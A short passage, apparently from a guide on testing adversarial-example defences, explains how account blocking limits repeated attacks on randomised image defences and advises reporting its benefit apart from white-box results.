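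Layering can also help the defender notice an attack. A login system can block an account after ten failed attempts, which limits how often an attacker can resubmit an image to a randomised defence. Kassis and colleagues point out that spam and phishing filters usually can't do this, because they keep no record linking one attempt to the next. Where blocking is possible, the tester should include it in the threat model and run the attack with the real query limit. Blocking does nothing against a white-box attacker who prepares the image offline and submits it once, so the tester should report its benefit in a separate column from the white-box results.
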